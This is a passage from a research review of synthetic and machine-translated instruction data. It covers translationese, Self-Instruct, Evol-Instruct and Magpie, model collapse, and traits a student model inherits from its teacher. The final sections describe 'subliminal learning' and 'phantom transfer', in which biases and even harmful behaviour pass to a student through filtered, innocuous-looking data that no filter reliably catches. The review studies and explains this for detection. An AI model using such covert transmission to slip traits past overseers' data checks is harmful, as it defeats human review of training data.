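With translated questions and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, native data leads by more than 40 points, or nearly a full grade per answer. In the other three rows it has no clear lead. Language quality does not easily explain this pattern, because models trained on translated data should be best suited to translated questions, but GPT-4-Turbo gave them lower scores there. Command R+'s scores showed no such difference on the same questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judges may have learned from translated data, but had no way to check. Until someone explains the lead in the first row, it is poor evidence that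 native data produces better answers.

The study also gives only one score per combination of model and data, with no measure of variation between runs, so leads of one or two points mean little unless they recur across models. Its models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may react differently. *The Art of Asking* (2025) builds on the finding by rewriting translated prompts, which worked much better than leaving them unchanged, but it doesn't retest native data.

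The largest problem is that the native and translated sets never had the same content. A cleaner test would keep the content and the model fixed and change only the wording.

### Does a model learn unnatural wording?

Li and colleagues ran a test of that kind on translation models. They took 31,621 example translations, from English into Chinese and from German into English, and prepared three versions. The first kept the original translations, the second replaced them with GPT-4's own, and the third used GPT-4 to revise the originals to sound more natural. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each version.

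They measured naturalness partly by perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 90 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 90 equally likely ones. Unnatural translations tend to score higher. Three professional translators also ranked the outputs from best (1) to worst (3). The table gives the results for Llama.

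| Training translations | Perplexity, into Chinese | Perplexity, into English | Average rank, into Chinese | Average rank, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 103.3 | 84.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New, by GPT-4 | 104.9 | 88.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Original, revised by GPT-4 | 90.0 | 72.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Training on the revised translations made the model's language clearly more natural. Training on GPT-4's new translations did not lower perplexity, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having a stronger model write the data. The revised translations also slightly raised an automatic estimate of translation quality, so the model did not become more natural by being less accurate. Deleting the least natural fifth of the original examples also improved naturalness and quality. These results are good evidence that models copy unnatural wording from fine-tuning data, but they cover only translation,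 where literal wording is especially tempting.

For ordinary instruction data, the most direct evidence comes from Swedish. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, tested models before and after instruction tuning on machine-translated data. Each test item pairs a better sentence with a worse one, and the model passes if it gives the better one lower perplexity. In one pair, both sentences mean "I enjoy drawing". *Jag njuter av att rita* follows the English word for word, while *Jag tycker om att rita* is what a Swede would normally say.

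The larger model in the table is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that AI Sweden, a national AI centre, had trained further on Scandinavian text. The smaller one has 135 million parameters, and Kunz trained it herself. The figures are the percentages of pairs each model passed, and guessing would give 50.

| Better sentence and its rival | 8B, before | 8B, after | 135M, before | 135M, after |
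|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar; words swapped or missing | 98.6 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.9 |
| Correct word; a learner's wrong word | 90.2 | 87.5 | 85.6 | 80.6 |
| Swedish idiom; the idiom with one word changed | 94.1 | 88.9 | 81.8 | 68.4 |
| Natural phrasing; phrasing copied from English | 82.1 | 59.7 | 69.4 | 50.0 |

Grammar barely suffered, but the larger model lost more than 22 points on natural phrasing and the smaller one fell to chance level. This happened even though the translation prompt for the smaller model's data had asked for idiomatic Swedish, and a check of 20 of the 456,780 conversations had turned up little obvious translationese. The drop came early in training, so using less translated data might not prevent it. Kunz suggests mixing in ordinary Swedish text or using a lower learning rate, but did not test either.

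There was no comparison model tuned on native Swedish instructions, so some of the loss may come from instruction tuning in general. Instruction data tends to be formal and technical, while many of the idiomatic sentences are closer to speech. Later results from Kunz and colleagues make this explanation more likely. On almost the same test of natural phrasing, Google's Gemma 3 12B passed 71% of pairs before post-training and 60% after, even though Google was not adapting the model to Swedish in particular. But EuroLLM-9B rose from 61% to 65%.

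Kunz and colleagues also tested 16 models on their newer set of 600 subtitle lines, which pairs a human translation of each line with an unnatural one from OPUS-MT. Only seven models favoured the human version more than half the time, and the best, the post-trained Gemma 3 12B, did so for 58% of the lines. AI Sweden's model fell from 57% to 53% after tuning on translated data, while six of the seven other models tested before and after post-training improved slightly. This is some evidence that the translated data caused the drop, but a change of four points on 600 lines is small.

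The prompt mattered more than the tuning. When Kunz and colleagues put the English line in the prompt and asked for a translation, all 16 models favoured the human version less than half the time. Gemma 3 12B dropped from 58% to 49%, then recovered to 57% when the prompt also included the five preceding lines of dialogue. A model that favours the natural phrase without the English line can thus still follow the English wording when the prompt includes it.

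### Does the source language matter?

Translated instruction data nearly always comes from English, so the effects of English as the source language are hard to separate from those of translation in general. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) instead trained small models from scratch on text that Gemma 3 27B had translated into English from 24 languages, and compared them with a model trained on text originally written in English. The study tested pretraining, not instruction tuning.

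With 100 megabytes of text, the models did about equally well at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. With a gigabyte, the model trained on original English judged 75.4% of the sentence pairs correctly, more than any model trained on translations. Among the translation-trained models with a full gigabyte, scores ranged from 69.0% for text translated from Javanese to 74.4% for text translated from Swedish. Source languages with syntax similar to English generally gave better results, with a correlation of 0.61. Translation quality made little difference to grammar scores, but it strongly predicted how well a model handled native English text overall.

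As in the work of Chen and colleagues, the texts differed in content as well as origin, so translation may not account for the whole gap. If the pattern also holds for translation from English, the translated data should damage a model's grammar less in Swedish than in Tamil, and the Swedish results above would be a mild case. Kunz expects stronger effects in smaller languages partly because machines translate into English better than into most other languages.

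### When translated data still helps

Chen and colleagues compared equal amounts of native and translated data, but developers rarely have that choice. More often, they must decide how to mix a small human-written dataset with a large translated one. *Aya Model* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning mT5, an older model with 13 billion parameters, on three mixtures of 25 million examples each. The scores are averages over four tests of tasks that were not in the training data.

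| Mixture | Aya Dataset | Translated data | Templates and other sources | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More human-written data | 25% | 45% | 30% | 73.9 |
| More translated data | 10% | 70% | 20% | 73.9 |
| More templates | 20% | 30% | 50% | 75.1 |

Raising the translated share from 45% to 70% did not lower the average score, and the developers chose that mixture for the final model. The translations covered 93 languages, compared with 64 for the human-written data. However, the comparison favors translated data because only about 200,000 human-written examples were available, so filling a quarter of the mixture meant repeating each of them roughly 31 times. The four tests were also multiple choice, so they provide little evidence of how naturally the model writes. Every mixture was at least 30% translated, so the experiment can't show how using translated data compares with using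 none.

Models trained on the Japanese data from Ma and colleagues, whose requests were machine-translated, were also capable. For a language such as Wolof, there may be no realistic alternative to translation. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used Google Translate to translate Alpaca, Dolly and several other English datasets, because so little Wolof text exists in digital form. Two native speakers rated 50 of the translated sentences for meaning and the quality of the Wolof. The paper treats the translations as imperfect but usable, and combines them with native and bilingual text.

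## How do models write instruction data, and what does it lack?

A model wrote both the requests and the answers in Alpaca, so datasets translated from it have that model's gaps as well as the translator's errors. Alpaca's method, Self-Instruct, uses a model to extend a small pool of human-written tasks. Of two later methods, Evol-Instruct rewrites existing requests to make them harder, and Magpie has a chat model generate requests without any examples.

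### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example. They used a version of GPT-3 that had not been through post-training, and repeated four steps:

1. Draw eight requests from the pool, six human-written and two model-written, and show them to the model, which adds new ones.
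2. Have the model decide whether each new request is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. Have the model write an input and an output. For classification tasks it writes the answer first and then an input to match. In the opposite order, most inputs fitted the same answer. For example, exercises in spotting grammar errors usually contained no errors.
4. Discard whatever fails the filters, and add the remaining requests to the pool.

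The main filter removes near-duplicates. A new request enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every existing request is below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other filters remove requests that are too long or too short, or that mention images or graphs.

This gave 52,445 requests with 82,439 input-output pairs. One of the researchers checked 200 records and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had an acceptable output and 54% were valid in every field. Training GPT-3 on this flawed data still raised its ROUGE-L score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. Much of the gain probably came from learning to answer at all, because before this training the model usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should have.

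*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) simplified the procedure and gave the same 175 tasks to text-davinci-003, a stronger model that had already been post-trained. The dataset cost less than $500.

### Evol-Instruct

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which has ChatGPT rewrite existing requests. In each round, a program randomly picks one of six operations for each request. Five make the request harder: adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding complicated input such as structured data. The sixth produces a new and rarer request in the same field. The prompt for adding a constraint allows only 10 to 20 extra words, so difficulty rises gradually.

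ChatGPT then answers the new request, and the program rejects the rewrite if it adds nothing to the original or copies phrases from the rewriting prompt. It also rejects a rewrite if the answer is shorter than 80 words and contains "sorry", which usually means ChatGPT had trouble with the request. The previous version of a rejected request then goes back into the pool for another attempt. Four rounds turned Alpaca's 52,000 requests into 250,000. But harder requests are not always better training data. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) reports that overly complex rewrites lowered the performance of the models trained on them.

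### Magpie

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates instructions without seed tasks or a written prompt. A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed format, called a chat template, with special markers showing where each turn begins and ends. Magpie gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because the model has learned to continue text in this format, it writes something a user might ask and then ends the turn. The program then adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the same model writes the answer.

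Repeating this with two Llama 3 models produced 4 million pairs. The method works even for models whose developers computed the loss only on the answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models retain an implicit memory of the requests in their training data, but they have not tested this. More than half of the larger model's requests are for information. Creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics are the next most common.

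### Why rare requests go missing

A model draws each token at random according to its estimated probabilities, so it writes common kinds of request most often. The usual settings strengthen this tendency. A temperature *T* changes a token's probability *p* to a value proportional to $p^{1/T}$. At a temperature of 0.7, a token that was ten times as probable as another becomes about 27 times as probable. Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most probable tokens. At 0.9, the value in *WizardLM*, the model never draws the least probable tokens, which together hold the last 10% of the probability.

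Repeatedly prompting the same model therefore produces fewer and fewer new requests. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a model that wrote exam questions in batches of five covered varied topics for the first 30 batches but eventually narrowed to a small set. Raising the temperature varies the wording more than the ideas. The missing requests may be the most valuable ones. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that generated data is most useful for rare, difficult or safety-relevant conversations, such as one in which a user stays confused for many turns, but that ordinary sampling seldom produces them.

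The seed tasks also limit the range of requests. Six of the eight examples in every Self-Instruct prompt come from 175 tasks written at one American university. Alpaca uses the same tasks, and Evol-Instruct's 250,000 requests derive from them through Alpaca. Magpie has no seed tasks, but if the model is reproducing requests from its post-training data, that hidden dataset limits the range similarly.

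Filters remove some of the unusual requests that remain. The limit on overlapping words, meant to increase variety, can reduce it. "What is the capital of Chad" shares five of its six words with "What is the capital of France", an overlap of 0.83, so whichever comes second is discarded. Evol-Instruct's rule about "sorry" removes subjects that ChatGPT handles badly or refuses to discuss. *SeRL* (2025), a method in which a model writes its own practice problems, drops requests that have fewer than three words, begin with a non-English character, or contain words such as "map", "file" or "draw". Each rule has a practical reason, but real users make the kinds of requests these rules remove.

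### How different are they from real requests?

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares questions that a model wrote to test a university's question-answering system with questions from its students.

| | Model-written | Students' |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Share about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Source documents needed for the answers | 165 | 53 |

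The model's questions were more than twice as long as the students' and covered more documents. Their main fault was the mix of topics. Students asked about class schedules over three times as often as the model did, and a quarter of the students' answerable questions needed a single document, the academic calendar. The gap in topics remained when the model generated only as many questions as the students had. These were test questions, but training data with the same fault would give a model too little practice with short, ordinary requests.

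Simulated users are also more cooperative than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), most general-purpose models playing customers were wordy and uniformly polite, and volunteered information that real customers left out. Customer-service agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

Comparisons of large general datasets show smaller and less consistent differences. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) provides the table's vocabulary scores, and *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) provides the figures for variety of meaning. In both columns, higher numbers mean more variety.

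| Dataset | Writers of the requests | Variety of vocabulary | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Chatbot users | 86.6 | 0.93 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chatbot users | 59.9 | – |
| Alpaca | Model | 64.1 | – |
| Evol-Instruct | Model | 60.2 | 0.88 |
| OpenHermes | Mostly models | 60.1 | 0.87 |
| Magpie | Model | – | 0.92 |

The last column comes from 10,000 requests per dataset. An embedding model turns each request into a vector *e* that represents its meaning, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

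$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

WildChat scores highest in both columns, but Magpie is only 0.01 behind, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has a less varied vocabulary than Alpaca even though real people wrote its requests. An average over pairs is also a poor measure of rare requests. If 1% of a dataset's requests are about unusual subjects, they appear in only about 2% of the pairs, so losing them all would barely change the score.

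Model-written data does better on other measures. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that divides a field into a tree of topics and generates data across it. Its output almost always covered more of the tree than real data did. This is partly because the topics came from the same project, and coverage doesn't measure how often people ask about each one. Real requests have the advantage that there are many to choose from. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a random sample of WildChat users was not always more diverse than recent synthetic datasets, but 5,000 users selected for diversity were more diverse than all of them.

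Variety in the data seems to help training. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) and *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) each propose a measure of variety that correlates with how well models perform after training on the data. Neither correlation shows whether people or models write better requests.

### Same teacher, different requests

Ma and colleagues compared requests written by people with requests written by models. Their dataset pairs real users' messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M with new answers from open models, while the existing Magpie data contains requests that the same models both wrote and answered. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on equal numbers of each and tested the resulting models on MT-Bench. This benchmark has 80 questions with follow-ups, in eight categories, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10.

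| Teacher model | Records in each dataset | Users' requests | Magpie's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

With the same teacher and number of records, models trained on users' requests scored 0.59 and 0.68 points higher than those trained on Magpie's. Scores typically varied by about 0.1 across five sampled answers to each question, so chance in the sampling does not explain the lead. This 0.1 does not include variation between training runs or between possible sets of test questions. With 300,000 records each, the lead was only 0.14 points, even though the 405B model answered the users' requests and a weaker 70B model answered Magpie's.

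The selection method may have favored the users' requests. To match the smaller Magpie set, Ma and colleagues had a model score the answers to about 453,000 requests and kept the top 11%. They followed Magpie's filtering method, but a larger pool allows stricter selection. Selection probably explains little of the result with Gemma's answers, since the full set of 453,671 records scored 6.40, well above Magpie's 5.82.

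The team also trained four base models on the full datasets. These comparisons are less controlled, because the Magpie set was smaller and its answers came from the 70B model.

| Base model | Users' requests, Llama 405B answers | Users' requests, Gemma answers | Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.82 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.79 | 6.58 | 6.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.10 | 6.92 | 5.61 |
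| OLMo 2 13B | 6.49 | 5.44 | 6.85 |

OLMo 2 did best when trained on Magpie. Ma and colleagues point out that this Magpie set contains conversations of several turns, while theirs has single questions and answers. OLMo 2 trained on users' requests with Llama's answers scored higher than the Magpie version on opening questions, 7.50 to 7.16, but lower on follow-ups, 5.39 to 6.50. The version trained on Gemma's answers scored lower than Magpie even on opening questions, at 6.95, so the missing follow-ups explain only part of Magpie's lead.

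The source of the answers affected scores far more than the source of the requests. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 when trained on the best original replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which chatbots wrote in 2023, and 6.82 when trained on new answers from the 405B model.

An earlier comparison favoured model-written requests. The *WizardLM* team trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 Evol-Instruct records and compared it with Vicuna, which was trained on 70,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users. Human judges gave WizardLM a win rate 12.4 percentage points higher on the team's own test, which included many difficult tasks, but only 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test. Which requests work best may therefore depend on how closely they resemble the test. The same concern applies to MT-Bench, since Lianmin Zheng and colleagues created both that test and LMSYS-Chat-1M. There is good evidence that users' requests are better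 for Llama 3.1 8B on MT-Bench, but little evidence for other models or tests.

### The Japanese datasets

For their Japanese datasets, Ma and colleagues had the same two teacher models answer the machine-translated requests in Japanese. They trained five base models on the results and tested them on a version of MT-Bench adapted to Japan's language, society and culture. With Gemma's answers, four of the five scored higher than their developers' own chat versions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 5.64, compared with 4.65 for its developer's version. All five also scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than versions trained on a Japanese Self-Instruct dataset generated by GPT-4, but that dataset had only 52,002 records, compared with about 450,000 in the Gemma dataset.

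To find out what the models had learned, the team compared Llama 3.1 8B with Swallow, a version further pretrained on Japanese text. Fine-tuning on the Japanese instruction data was enough to improve writing, role-play and science answers. It helped much less in the humanities category, which includes Japanese history and social manners. The extra pretraining made a clear difference there. Fine-tuning alone hardly changed scores on academic tests in Japanese.

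Ma and colleagues conclude that a model needs pretraining in a language to learn its culture-specific knowledge. But their experiment had no native Japanese requests, and the translated ones came from a mainly English dataset that probably contains few questions about Japanese manners. The experiment therefore shows that a large set of translated requests didn't supply the knowledge, but not whether native ones would. Chen and colleagues found that native Chinese data barely improved Qwen's scores on Chinese exams, which suggests that native requests might not have added much either.

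### Training on a model's own output

When a model learns from its own text and then writes the next training set, small losses can build up. Suppose that one request in 50,000 concerns Wolof grammar, and that a model copies these proportions perfectly when it writes 50,000 new requests. The chance that none of them concerns Wolof grammar is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{50{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%.$$

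If a rare topic is missing from the generated set and the next model learns only from that set, it has no examples from which to relearn the topic. Researchers call this loss of rare material, and the decline in quality that follows, model collapse.

Stereotypes can grow in the same process. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the training data for the next round, for five rounds. Depending on the run, it either completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens or wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. Each round began from either the previous round's model or the same starting model.

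To measure bias, the team had the model choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they subtracted the success rate for women from the rate for men, then averaged the squares of these differences. After training on the human biographies, the model had a gap of 13.18 on this measure and scored 42.1% on the MMLU exams, where guessing gives 25%.

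| Start of each round | Biographies | Gap, round 1 | Highest gap | Gap, round 5 | MMLU, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | Completed | 15.84 | 20.37 | 19.38 | 32.1 |
| Previous model | Written whole | 16.36 | 18.82 | 13.45 | 24.6 |
| Same starting model | Completed | 17.51 | 18.34 | 17.92 | 39.1 |
| Same starting model | Written whole | 16.39 | 19.66 | 18.90 | 37.3 |

The gap rose in the first round of all four runs, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. Bias can therefore grow before scores on a general test drop much. This happened even with the completed biographies, where people had written almost half of the text. Later rounds are harder to interpret. Proskurina and colleagues found that the gap grew less when each round restarted from the same model, but that holds only for the completed biographies. In the run that ended with the smallest gap, the model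 did no better than guessing on MMLU by the end, so the small gap is weak evidence of fairness.

Perplexity improved over the same five rounds, from 16.07 to 10.55 in the first run in the table. The team measured it on each round's own training data, so the improvement may mean only that the generated text had become more predictable. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured perplexity on human-written encyclopedia text instead. As Llama 3 8B trained repeatedly on text generated at a high temperature, its perplexity got worse in every round. A developer who measures perplexity only on generated text could miss this decline.

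The biography study used continued pretraining. Luo and colleagues also tested instruction tuning, with five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the original human data throughout. In each of five rounds, they added newly generated records and retrained from the same base model. GPT-5 mini checked and labelled the answers. The table averages their results over the five models and four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

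| Training data after five rounds | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the initial models) | 55.5% |
| Human data only | 56.6% |
| Human data plus Self-Instruct data | 55.9% |
| Human data plus data aimed at the model's weaknesses | 57.4% |

Performance did not collapse when models were also trained on the human data, but adding Self-Instruct data gave a worse average than human data alone. The differences are small, about the size of the variation between training runs on some of the tests, but they appear in all five models.

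One possible reason is that a model left to choose its own exercises tends to write ones it can already do. In an analysis of school mathematics, Llama 3 8B trained on generated data improved at skills it already had, such as problems about money, and got worse at weak ones, such as algebra. The method in the last row of the table instead finds skills the model lacks, requests problems that need them, and selects those on which the model's plausible answers disagree. Without the search for weak skills, Llama 3 8B averaged 43.2%, slightly below its initial score, instead of 45.2%. The skill estimates are approximate because a language model labeled the skills each problem needed and no expert checked the labels.

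Human data prevents the worst decline when developers keep it in every round and add generated data to it. Each new model then still trains on the rare requests in the original set. Luo and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues that adding data this way can keep test error within a fixed limit. They also cite a 2025 result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that some harm can persist unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. The two results are compatible because a limited error can still be higher than the error with human data alone, as it was for Self-Instruct. The human share also falls as generated data accumulates. If each round adds as much generated data as there is human data, the human share is one sixth after five rounds. Because GPT-5 mini checked the answers throughout, the experiment does not show how well human data would protect a model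 without such a check.

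## What does a model pick up from the model that wrote its training data?

A model trained on generated data (the student) can learn more than topics and a way of answering from the model that wrote the data (the teacher). People or programs can look for some of the traits it picks up in the text, such as long answers, a harsh tone, stereotypes or frequent refusals. Experiments since 2025 have found that students also acquire traits that no reader could detect in the text.

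### Length, toxicity and stereotypes

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic study of visible traits. They had two models, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, answer Alpaca's 52,000 requests, which were not chosen to bring out any particular trait. They then trained three student models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, on each set of answers, so in two of the six pairings a model learned from its own answers.

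General test scores barely changed, but answers more than doubled in length when Llama 2 7B learned from Mixtral and when Mixtral learned from Llama 2 7B. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six pairings, and by up to 40% when Mixtral was trained on Llama's answers. On BBQ, a test for stereotyped answers, Llama 2 13B's disability-bias score rose from 7.71% to 13.88% after it learned from the 7B model.

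The students did not simply move toward their teachers. Neither Llama nor Mixtral became briefer after learning from the other, as one of them would have if both had moved toward their teachers. Llama 2 13B's bias scores in the other BBQ categories tended to fall, and some students became less biased after learning from a more biased teacher. A student learns only from its teacher's responses to the requests in the dataset. The toxicity test uses openings that may provoke offensive text, and the Alpaca responses reveal little about how a teacher handles those.

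The rise in toxicity may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the teachers. Shimabucoro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers can make a model lose some of its safety training. All six students learned from model-written answers, so the experiment can't show whether human-written ones would have had the same effect.

### Preferences as judges

The students' preferences as judges also shifted after training. Shimabucoro and colleagues had them choose between pairs of answers written by various models, and compared their choices with people's. The table gives percentages before and after training.

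| Judge | Teacher | Chose answers from Llama-based models | Chose answers from Mixtral-based models | Agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Llama 2 7B | 39.4 → 43.8 | 58.9 → 55.4 | 67.3 → 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mixtral | 47.0 → 43.7 | 52.6 → 54.9 | 51.9 → 56.5 |

Both judges' preferences shifted a few points toward answers from their teacher's model family. Their agreement with people changed more, rising with the stronger teacher and falling with the weaker one. The model being trained still mattered more than the data, since Mixtral continued to favour answers from Mixtral-based models after learning from Llama.

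### Selecting traits on purpose

Developers can also use this process deliberately, which Shimabucoro and colleagues call active inheritance. They generated several answers to each request, using either ten from Llama 2 7B or answers from five different models. They then measured a trait in each answer and trained the student only on the one with the highest score, or the lowest for toxicity. Control students were trained on answers picked at random from the same pool. The method needs no reward model and works with any trait that a program can score.

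| Trait | Student | Source of answers | Before training | Random answers | Selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Mixtral | Llama 2 7B | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |
| Toxicity | Llama 2 7B | Five models | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Mixtral | Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| Length in tokens | Mixtral | Llama 2 7B | 148 | 290 | 313 |
| Length in tokens | Llama 2 7B | Five models | 196 | 344 | 326 |

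Training on answers selected for low toxicity clearly reduced toxicity, while training on randomly chosen answers left it about the same or made it worse. Selecting long answers had much less effect on length. Random answers nearly doubled the length of Mixtral's responses, and choosing the longest answers added only 23 more tokens. With five teachers, selecting for length gave Llama shorter responses than random choice did.

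Selecting training data for one trait can introduce another. In a published example of reduced toxicity, the trained model declines to continue an insulting text and explains that it can't use profanity. A low toxicity score may therefore be partly due to more frequent refusals, which the study did not measure.

### Traits visible only across a whole dataset

Some traits are too faint to see in any single answer but show up in the average over many. In work from 2026, Andrew Draganov and colleagues gave teacher models a bias toward a subject such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, had them answer open-ended requests, and removed every answer that mentioned the subject. Student models from other families still picked up the bias when trained on the remaining answers. No filter the team tried removed it reliably, even when they specified what to look for.

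Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for traces in this kind of data from three newer teachers: GPT-4.1, Gemma 12B and Qwen3 14B. They turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning, subtracted the vector of an unbiased model's answer to the same request, and averaged the differences:

$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\phi(a_i) - \phi(\tilde a_i)\big)$$

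Here *a* is an answer in the dataset, *ã* is the unbiased answer, φ converts text to a vector, and *N* is the number of answers. They then listed the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that were closest to the result and checked whether any was related to the hidden subject.

When the unbiased answers came from the same teacher, the list contained a related term for 97% of the biased datasets, with false alarms in 7% of the other comparisons. When the teacher was unknown and the unbiased answers came from other models, the best method found 57%, with 11% false alarms. This is partly because the same bias appeared in different words depending on the teacher. For the United Kingdom, the closest words were *telly*, *bloke* and *Mum* with GPT-4.1, but *Antiques*, *Vintage* and *Literary* with Gemma. Without unbiased answers from the same teacher, it is hard to separate the teacher's ordinary style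 from the bias.

These cases were easy in one respect, because a biased teacher wrote every answer in each dataset. The method also finds the subject of a teacher's bias but doesn't show whether the bias is for or against it.

### Learning a preference from numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a trait from data that has nothing to do with it, which they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment with open models. It has four steps:

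1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before a conversation, tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student, which is the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies. It then answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

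Student models often name their teacher's favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original work by Cloud and colleagues, students of an owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data was program code or worked mathematics. When they fine-tuned teachers to behave harmfully, students trained on numbers from those teachers picked up the behaviour, even after the team had removed numbers with negative associations.

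### Why teacher and student must share a base model

The effect largely disappears when the student starts from a different model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 on numbers from a 7B teacher with a preference for cats. The 7B student named cats in 67.7% of its answers, up from 2.0%. In the other four sizes, the rate changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points. Training Qwen on numbers from OLMo, or OLMo on numbers from Qwen, did not pass on the preference either.

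*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the set-up of a smaller experiment by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain this. Two identical networks each have ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and a few extra outputs with no task. One network, the teacher, learns to recognise digits. The other, the student, then learns to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. Although the student is never trained on digits, labels or the teacher's digit outputs, it recognises more than half of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

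The shared starting point makes this possible. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, and suppose that learning digits moved the teacher by a small amount δ. The student adjusts its weights to match the teacher's outputs. If *J* describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights, and η is the learning rate, the student's first step and its overlap with the teacher's change are approximately

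$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta, \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The overlap can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from its teacher, whatever images it trains on. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. The formula covers only one step, but Kitkana and Arora (2026) found in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that the overlap stayed weakly positive throughout training in the digit experiment and helped cause the transfer.

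The argument doesn't directly cover the number lists, because there the teacher and student have identical weights and differ only in the system prompt. Blank and colleagues found that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity. They computed the vector by averaging the difference in activity with and without the instruction to love cats. Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. Students acquired almost none of the preference for cats when the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, but did acquire it when they replaced the teacher's prompt with the vector.

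This also explains why some traits don't transfer. Directly adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not change the model's favourite animal, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers. But the vector isn't the whole explanation, since in some tests cancelling it in a trained student removed only a little over half of the preference.

A student model may learn something closer to a topic than a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher instructed to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. But students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely named them as favourites.

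### Transfer through faithful paraphrases

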